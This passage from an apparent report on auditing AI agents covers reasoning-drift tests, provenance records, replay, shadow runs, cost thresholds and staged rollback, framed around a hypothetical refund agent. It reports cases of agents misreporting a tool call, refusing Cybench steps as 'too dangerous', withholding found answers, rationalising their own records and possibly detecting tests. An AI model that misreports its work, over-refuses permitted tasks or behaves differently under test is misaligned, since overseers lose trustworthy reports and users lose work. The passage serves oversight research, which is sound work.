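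$$D = 1 - \frac{\mathbf g\cdot\mathbf p}{\|\mathbf g\|\,\|\mathbf p\|}$$

A score of zero means the two averages point the same way. The operator investigates when $D$ exceeds a threshold. One common method sets the threshold by splitting the 500 baseline texts into two halves and measuring how much their averages differ by chance. This makes the threshold too low, because the real comparison includes an average of only 100 texts, which is noisier than an average of 250. In the researchers' simulation, this method flagged about 90% of healthy high-risk agents, when the intended rate was 5%. Drawing random samples of 500 and 100 from the approved texts, to match the real comparison, fixed the problem.

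With the corrected threshold, the test flagged all seven agents with planted drift and none of the ten healthy ones. This is weak evidence that it would work on a real agent, because the vectors were random numbers rather than real text and the planted drift was large, at 3.3 to 8.3 times the threshold. Narayanan and Nagaraj acknowledge that reasoning can be unfaithful, and they treat a shift in the text as a reason for review, not as proof of a fault.

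The proposed response to an alarm is sensible and would also suit a chart of reason codes. When the score is slightly above the threshold, a person reads a random sample of recent reasoning while the agent keeps working. The operator takes the agent offline only if the score exceeds 1.5 times the threshold or the smaller alarm lasts too long. A false alarm then usually requires an hour or two of reading.

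### Records built for queries

Reading a sample is slow, and some questions are easier to answer by searching every record. In *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents*, Vispute and Kadam (2026) propose a format for such searches called the Agent Execution Record. They work at Oracle and designed it around an agent that diagnoses faults in databases and cloud systems.

For each step, the agent records its intent (why it chose the action), the tools it called and what they returned, its observation (what it concluded from the result), and its inference (what that means for the rest of the task). The record also includes every version of the plan, the final verdict with a confidence score, the steps that support the verdict, and the model and prompt versions.

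| Field | Entry (invented) |
|---|---|
| Intent | Check for proof of payment |
| Tool call and result | List attachments: "receipt.pdf" |
| Observation | No photo of a receipt |
| Inference | Missing receipt, so refuse |

With these records, the auditor could list every missing-receipt refusal where the attachment tool returned a PDF, and count them by month. The query covers all 1,300 refusals and uses the tool's output rather than the agent's account of it. Vispute and Kadam suggest other queries, such as how often experts disagree with the agent when its confidence is below 0.7, or what evidence most often precedes a wrong diagnosis.

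They argue that operators should capture reasons during the work because reconstructing them later is unreliable. Two runs can make the same check for different reasons, one because it was next on a list and the other because of an error message. The tool calls would be identical, and the agent may not have explained itself elsewhere. This is a good argument for an intent field. But in their examples the field contains free text, so an auditor would still need a codebook to count intents across thousands of cases.

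The agent also writes these fields itself, and Vispute and Kadam accept that it may rationalize its actions or fill the fields with plausible but empty text. As a partial check, separate software logs the agent's tool requests, shell commands and file changes, and a script scores how well the agent's record matches this log. The score falls if the agent hid a call, invented one or misreported its inputs, but it doesn't measure whether the stated intent was the real one. The researchers have published a plan for evaluating the format, but no results yet.

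### Dating a change

An auditor who knows when a shift began has fewer possible causes to consider. Suppose the shop's daily counts show missing-receipt refusals climbing from the 6th of the second month. The model, prompt and rule versions are the same in the records from the 5th and the 7th, so those three are unlikely to be the cause. The share of attachments in PDF format also starts to rise on the 6th, which suggests that the cause lies in the customers' files.

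Version fields don't cover everything that can change. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) lists other sources of drift, including the document retrieval system, the tools and user feedback. Staff can also edit a prompt without updating its version number. To catch this, Narayanan and Nagaraj recommend comparing a hash of the running prompt with the registered one at every call and suspending the agent if they differ. They also recommend suspending it whenever the provider changes the model and building a new baseline before restarting it. That makes sense for a bank, but a shop handling refunds could probably keep the agent running and mark the date of the model change on its charts.

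Dates don't help much when two things change on the same day. Vispute and Kadam's format allows what they call mock replay, which runs an old case through a new model or prompt using the recorded tool results. If the shop had changed both the model and the prompt on the 6th, it could replay the first month's requests with only the new prompt, then with only the new model, and see which one reproduced the shift. But if the new model looks up something the old one didn't, there is no recorded result to return.

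### What monitoring has caught and missed

Vispute and Kadam mention an error from their own deployment in which an agent reported that it had searched the Montreal region, but its tool call contained "region=Ashburn". An auditor who read only the report would have had no reason to doubt it. Comparing the report with the logged tool call exposes the error, even if the auditor doesn't know why the agent made it.

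Dubois and colleagues describe a case in which models scored unexpectedly low on Cybench, a set of 40 cybersecurity challenges. When the researchers read some of the transcripts, they found that agents had declined important steps, often calling them "too dangerous", or had stopped halfway. The score alone would have suggested that the models lacked the skill. But the researchers read the transcripts only because they had expected a higher score, and they might not have questioned a more plausible one. They recommend comparing any pattern with a baseline and checking it against a second signal, such as whether agents that seem to be struggling also make more errors.

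Logs can also contain a fault that nobody notices. Dubois and colleagues cite AgentHarm, a test of whether agents carry out harmful requests, in which error messages displayed a file path containing the word "benchmark". A model could have inferred from the path that it was being tested, but researchers noticed this only later. Zhang and colleagues' coffee-ordering agent had a similar problem, because its automatic check did not use a language model's notes about faulty orders.

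Karvonen and Marks exposed the bias in their hiring tests only by comparing decisions on the same résumé under different names. Even a careful reading of the stated reasons wouldn't have revealed it.

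## When is the evidence strong enough to change a rule?

By the end of its second month, the refund shop knows that missing-receipt refusals have risen and that many of those customers had attached a PDF. That isn't yet enough evidence to tell the agent to accept PDFs. A reason that appears often in the logs is only a hypothesis about why the agent refuses people, and it doesn't show what would happen under another rule. Some of the customers who sent PDFs may also have missed the 30-day window, and some of the PDFs may be delivery notes. Kirgis and colleagues advise evaluators not to make causal claims from logs without an experiment or something close to one.

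### Four faults behind the same reason

Four different situations can produce the reason "missing receipt", and each needs a different response.

| Fault | What the auditor finds | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The rule is wrong | The agent followed the rule, but the shop would want to pay this refund | Rewrite the rule |
| The agent misapplies the rule | The rule already allows the document that the agent rejected | Fix the prompt, the tools or the model |
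| The input is incomplete | The customer has a receipt, but it never reached the file | Repair the upload form, or ask the customer before refusing |
| The refusal was right | The customer has no valid claim | Leave the rule alone |

Suppose the shop's rule asks for "a photo of the receipt", a phrase chosen before most receipts arrived by email. The agent applies it literally and rejects emailed receipts, so the rule is at fault. If the rule asked for "proof of purchase", the agent would be misapplying it by rejecting them, and the shop should find out why before changing the rule.

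Reading logs can show that an instruction is causing refusals. AssistantBench, a test of web research, includes an instruction not to guess. Kapoor and colleagues found that some models, including Claude Opus 4.1, withheld answers even when they had found the necessary information, because they weren't sure it was sufficient. Deleting the instruction might fix this, but it might also lead to more wrong answers, so someone would have to test the change.

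The stated reason can also point to the wrong fault, as a review of American health insurance shows. In Medicare Advantage, private insurers run health plans for people on Medicare, the public program mainly for older Americans, and must cover whatever Medicare covers. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022) describes a review of 500 refusals by 15 large insurers in one week of June 2019. Half were refusals to approve a treatment in advance, and half to pay for one already given. Coding experts read every file, and physicians examined the medical records in some of them.

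An estimated 13% of the refused treatments and 18% of the refused payments met the rules. Some insurers had applied clinical criteria that aren't in Medicare's rules, such as requiring an X-ray before a more advanced scan. Others said a request lacked documentation, but the physicians found that the records already in the file were enough. An auditor who believed that reason would have asked doctors to send more paperwork. Most of the wrongly refused payments came from staff who overlooked a document or from software that hadn't been programmed or updated correctly.

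Appeals would have given different figures. In 2018, insurers reversed on appeal 86,193 of about 1.5 million refusals of advance approval, or roughly 6%. An earlier report by the inspector general found that insurers reversed about 75% of the refusals that people appealed in 2014–2016. The years differ, but neither figure is a good substitute for the 13% found by reading a random sample.

The inspector general's recommendations matched the causes the review found. The office asked Medicare's administrators to issue guidance on when insurers may use their own clinical criteria, because the existing guidance was too vague to settle whether those refusals were allowed. It also asked them to update their audits and to make insurers address the staff and software errors. The administrators agreed to all three, but that didn't guarantee they would make the changes. In March 2022, they still hadn't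 carried out recommendations on refusals that the 2018 report had made.

### A good diagnosis can still predict the wrong effect

An auditor can find the right fault and still be wrong about what a change will do. *Beyond the Black Box* (Luo, Wen and colleagues, 2026) shows how often this can happen in software tuning. It describes an agent that adjusts the settings of a solver, a program that finds the best solution to problems such as production schedules. After each run, the agent reads a profile of the solver's log, identifies where the time went, changes one or more settings, and predicts how particular entries in the next log will differ. After the next run, it records the prediction as confirmed, refuted or unexplained.

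The agent recorded 2,505 clear verdicts, marking 750 predictions as confirmed (30%), 1,582 as refuted (63%) and 173 as unexplained (7%). Luo and colleagues caution that these are the agent's own labels and that "confirmed" may apply to only part of a prediction, so 30% is not an estimate of how often its explanations were correct. Experts checked 60 verdicts against the logs and judged the attached explanations supported in 45 cases, contradicted in nine and based on insufficient evidence in six. In one contradicted case, the agent had predicted that the solver would spend less time on each search step and marked this as confirmed because the run was faster. The run was faster because it took fewer steps, while the time per step had more than doubled.

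These percentages don't apply to refund rules. The agent was exploring, and many of its later ideas probably had little chance of working. But it could rerun the same problem with one setting changed, which a shop can't do with a month of customers.

The tuning still worked despite many wrong predictions, because separate software timed every run and normally kept a change only if it improved speed by at least 2%. On the largest set of problems, the agent made the solver 1.58 times as fast as its default settings did, compared with 1.15 and 1.16 times for two tuners that didn't read the log of each run. About a fifth of the final configurations (56 of 274) built on at least one gain that the agent had marked as unexplained. That is acceptable for a solver, but a shop that has to justify its rules to customers is less free to adopt a change it can't explain.

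Luo and colleagues had earlier given an agent the raw logs and watched how it used them. In their view, someone who reads a log correctly can use it to rank possible changes and rule some out, but has to run the solver again to find out which one helps. For example, making the solver search harder for good early solutions cut one run from 2,869 seconds to about 40, but slowed three others.

Their agent also showed why it helps to change one thing at a time. On one problem, it raised a setting that controls two techniques, and the solver finished in 484.5 seconds. When the agent tried each technique alone, the solver took 568.0 seconds with the first and 60.5 with the second, so the first had been cancelling most of the second's benefit. If the shop starts accepting PDFs and extends the 30-day window in the same week, it could miss a similar conflict.

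### Replaying old requests

The easiest way to test a new rule is to run it on logged cases. The shop runs the stored requests from both months through the agent with the new wording and lists every decision that changes. Accepting PDFs should turn some missing-receipt refusals into approvals and change no other decisions.

Any other changes are a warning. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) reports experiments in which well-meant additions to a prompt had mixed effects on a model's formatting, use of sources and ability to follow instructions, improving some and worsening others. A sentence about PDFs might make the refund agent more lenient about late requests. The replay should cover all kinds of request, including approved ones. The shop should also replay the requests under the old rule, to see how many decisions change from run to run even when the rule stays the same.

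Replay can't show how people will respond to the new rule. Once customers know that the shop takes PDFs, some who had given up will apply, and others may submit altered receipts, since a PDF is easier to edit than paper. Kirgis and colleagues expect that as soon as companies deploy customer service agents, users will try to talk them into breaking policy. The old log also lacks customers' replies to any new question the agent asks, such as a request for an order number.

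### Keeping some cases back

A rule, like a codebook, can fit too closely to the cases that prompted it. The shop should set aside some requests before anyone drafts the new wording, then test the finished rule on those requests once.

Suppose the shop instead drafts ten versions of the rule and keeps whichever looks best. Each version turns a different set of 50 refusals into approvals, and in the long run 70% of the approvals under any version would be valid. The best of the ten will still show about 80% on average, by luck. If the shop required 75% to adopt a rule, it would then be likely to adopt one that doesn't meet that standard. Testing the winner on 50 fresh cases would usually bring the figure back towards 70%.

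*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, 2026) sets out strict conditions for testing a proposed change. The operator fixes the measures and margins in advance and freezes the proposed version before drawing a fresh sample. If anyone uses the results to revise the proposal, the revised version needs a new sample. The paper is about agents that propose changes to their own prompts and tools, but the conditions also suit rules that people write.

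The proposal passes if it does enough good on at least one main measure and not too much harm on any protected one:

$$\Delta_{\text{main}} \ge \delta \quad\text{and}\quad \Delta_k \ge -\epsilon_k \ \text{ for every protected measure } k$$

Here each $\Delta$ is the new version's score minus the comparison version's score, $\delta$ is the smallest improvement worth having, and $\epsilon_k$ is the largest loss the operator will tolerate on measure $k$. The low end of the interval for each difference has to meet its margin. For the shop, the main measure might be the share of PDF claims decided correctly, and a protected measure might be accuracy on late requests. Mandatory limits, such as which accounts the agent may open, are not part of the calculation, so a high score can't make up for breaking one.

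Lonkar also warns that a change can raise an automated judge's ratings without improving the decisions. For example, an LLM judge may rate the refund agent's decisions higher because the new wording makes the agent write more confident reasons. He would therefore repeat the comparison between the judge and a trusted procedure, such as human review, for every proposal. He has tested the statistics in a simulation but not on a real agent.

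### The shadow run

In a shadow run, the agent decides each new request under both rules, but only the old rule's decision takes effect. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends shadow runs for high-risk uses in medicine because the operator can check accuracy and safety without putting patients at risk.

Live cases can expose faults that earlier tests miss. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) compared shadow runs with tests in an isolated environment for AI systems that control robots. On average, in each repetition of the experiment, the shadow run revealed 8 cases of unstable retries and 17 of drift from policy that the isolated tests missed. The isolated tests found none of the unstable retries, which appeared only under live timing. Timing matters less for a refund agent, but its shadow run would include current customers, files and upload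 problems.

Running the rules side by side also keeps other changes from skewing the comparison. Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers swap a model's weights without notice and keep its name, but in a shadow run a swap would affect both rules alike.

The refund shop tries the new rule on 2,000 new requests, and 80 refusals become approvals. The shop mixes those 80 requests with others and hides the old and new decisions, so that reviewers can judge blind whether each refund is due. They find 68 of the 80 valid, or 85%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 76% to 91%.

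The shop doesn't need to know the right answer for the other 1,920 requests to compare the rules, because any errors on those requests are the same under both rules. If the new rule had also turned some approvals into refusals, the reviewers would have needed to judge those too.

### How many of the new approvals must be valid?

Whether 85% is good enough depends on what mistakes cost. Suppose a wrong refusal costs 40, in lost custom and staff time, and a wrong approval costs 100. Let $v$ be the share of the affected requests that are valid. Refusing all of them costs $40v$ per request on average, because only the valid ones are mistakes. Approving all of them costs $100(1-v)$. Approval is cheaper when

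$$100(1-v) < 40v$$

which rearranges to

$$v > \frac{100}{100+40} \approx 0.71$$

In general, the threshold is the cost of a wrong approval divided by the sum of the two costs. If the two costs were equal, it would be 50%.

The whole interval lies above 71%, so the evidence favors the new rule. Refusing the 80 requests would have cost 2,720 (68 × 40), and approving them 1,200 (12 × 100), so the new rule saves 1,520 on 2,000 requests. If the true share were only 76%, it would still save about 510.

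However, the shop would need to review more cases if a wrong approval cost more than about 125, because the threshold would then be inside the interval. At a cost of 150, for example, the threshold would be 79%.

A rule can also lose money on one group of requests even if it does well on average. Perhaps 60 of the 80 requests were for cheap items and 57 of those were valid, while only 11 of the 20 for expensive items were. The shop might then want to accept PDFs only for cheap items. But with 20 cases, the interval for expensive items runs from about 34% to 74%, so the true share could still be above 71%. And someone who looks through enough groups will find one that does badly by chance. If the shop narrows the rule for this reason, or to exclude whatever the 12 invalid PDFs had in common, it should test the narrower rule on new requests. Its score on the original 80 would be weak evidence,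 because the shop used those cases to choose the exception.

### Who sets the costs

The decision depends as much on the figures of 40 and 100 as on the review. If the shop had put the cost of a wrong refusal at 10, approval would be worthwhile only if more than 91% of the claims were valid, and the same 68 valid claims would count against the rule. The shop might choose a figure that low if it considered only its own accounts, since a customer who gives up without complaining costs it nothing that month.

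Kirgis and colleagues argue that the companies deploying agents know best which risks matter and what tolerances are acceptable. Companies do know what a chargeback or a complaint costs them, but they may also gain from the errors. The inspector general's review began from this concern, because Medicare Advantage insurers receive a fixed sum per patient and can make money by refusing care. An insurer's own estimate of the harm from a wrong refusal would leave out most of what the patient loses.

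At the least, the shop should write down the costs before it sees the shadow results, and someone whose pay doesn't depend on the refund budget should approve them. Where a refusal can deprive someone of treatment or a home, a regulator or the law may need to set a minimum cost for refusals.

American bank regulators recommend a similar separation of roles. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued with two other agencies, calls for "effective challenge" of models by experts with enough independence to be objective and enough standing to get changes made. It warns that the people who develop a model and those who validate it may have conflicting incentives. Banks should generally validate a model before first using it, and how often they revalidate it depends partly on how often and how much it changes. They should also compare its outputs with actual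 outcomes and consider adjusting it when errors exceed limits they have set.

This guidance replaced the 2011 rules, but it isn't enforceable, and it excludes generative and agentic AI as well as plain rule-based software. A bank that let a language model apply written lending rules would have to work out its own controls, according to a footnote in the guidance. The agencies promised to ask for information on banks' use of generative and agentic AI "in the near future", according to the law firm Davis Polk (2026). In July, the consultancy CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described the request as planned.

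### Staged release and rollback

After a successful shadow run, the shop can let the new rule decide a small share of requests, which engineers call a canary release. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) puts this step between shadow mode and full deployment, and adds that operators should test their monitoring and their means of reversing the change before the full release. A plan described in *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) also includes an independent review at that point.

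The length of the trial depends on how often the new rule changes a decision. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* suggests sending 5–10% of traffic to a new prompt and watching it for 24 to 48 hours, which would be long enough to notice crashes or a surge in complaints. But the refund agent gets about 330 requests a day, and the new rule changes only 4% of decisions. Two days at 10% of traffic would produce about three new approvals, far too few to tell 85% from 71%. The shop would need about a month to get 40.

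Before changing a rule, an organization should decide what would make it restore the old one. Otherwise, someone who likes the new rule can always explain away the latest bad case. For example, it could restore the old rule if 12 or more of the first 40 new approvals prove invalid. If 85% of such claims are valid, as in the shadow run, the chance of a needless rollback is only about 1%. If only 60% are valid, the chance of a rollback is about 93%. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) suggests automatic triggers for other problems, such as leaked data or an unusual pattern of tool calls.

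Staff have to review these approvals themselves. A fall in appeals wouldn't be good evidence for the new rule, because customers who get a refund have nothing to appeal, whether or not their PDF was genuine.

The shop should randomly assign each customer to one rule and keep them under it, so that nobody can get a different answer by asking twice. It also needs to compare the two groups over the same days. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) points out that when conditions are already shifting, the period used for the comparison shifts too. If the number of PDFs is still rising, last month's refusals are a poor baseline for this month's approvals. During the trial, though, the shop will refuse some people whose PDFs it would accept from others. It can limit the unfairness by reopening those refusals if it adopts the new rule.

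Fraudsters may not notice a trial that covers a tenth of requests, so the shop has to keep reviewing a sample after the full release. At 10,000 requests a month, the shadow results imply 340 valid new approvals and 60 invalid ones. With the same costs, another 76 invalid claims a month, less than 1% of all requests, would cancel the benefit.

Restoring the old rule wouldn't recover the money. As Lonkar points out, rollback restores a configuration but can't undo what the agent has already done outside it. A staged release limits how many decisions the agent makes before anyone knows whether the new rule works, so it is most valuable when those decisions are hard to reverse.

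### Changing rules too often

If reviewing the logged reasons turns up a new idea every week, the shop may be tempted to change the rules every week. If it does, each change takes effect before the previous one has produced enough appeals to judge it. The control charts lose their baseline, and customers with the same claim get different answers depending on the date.

Frequent testing also makes it more likely that a useless change will pass. If each test passes a useless change 5% of the time, there is a 64% chance that at least one of 20 useless changes will pass. Lonkar's method deals with this by dividing a single allowance for error among all the proposals, so each has to meet a stricter standard than it would if tested alone.

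Small losses can also add up. Suppose the shop accepts any change that lowers accuracy on late requests by no more than one point compared with the current rule. Ten changes could each pass this test but lower accuracy by ten points in total. Lonkar would compare protected measures with a fixed earlier version, so that losses from successive changes count together. When that version becomes too old to be useful, the operator tests the new reference version directly against it and adds any permitted loss to a running total.
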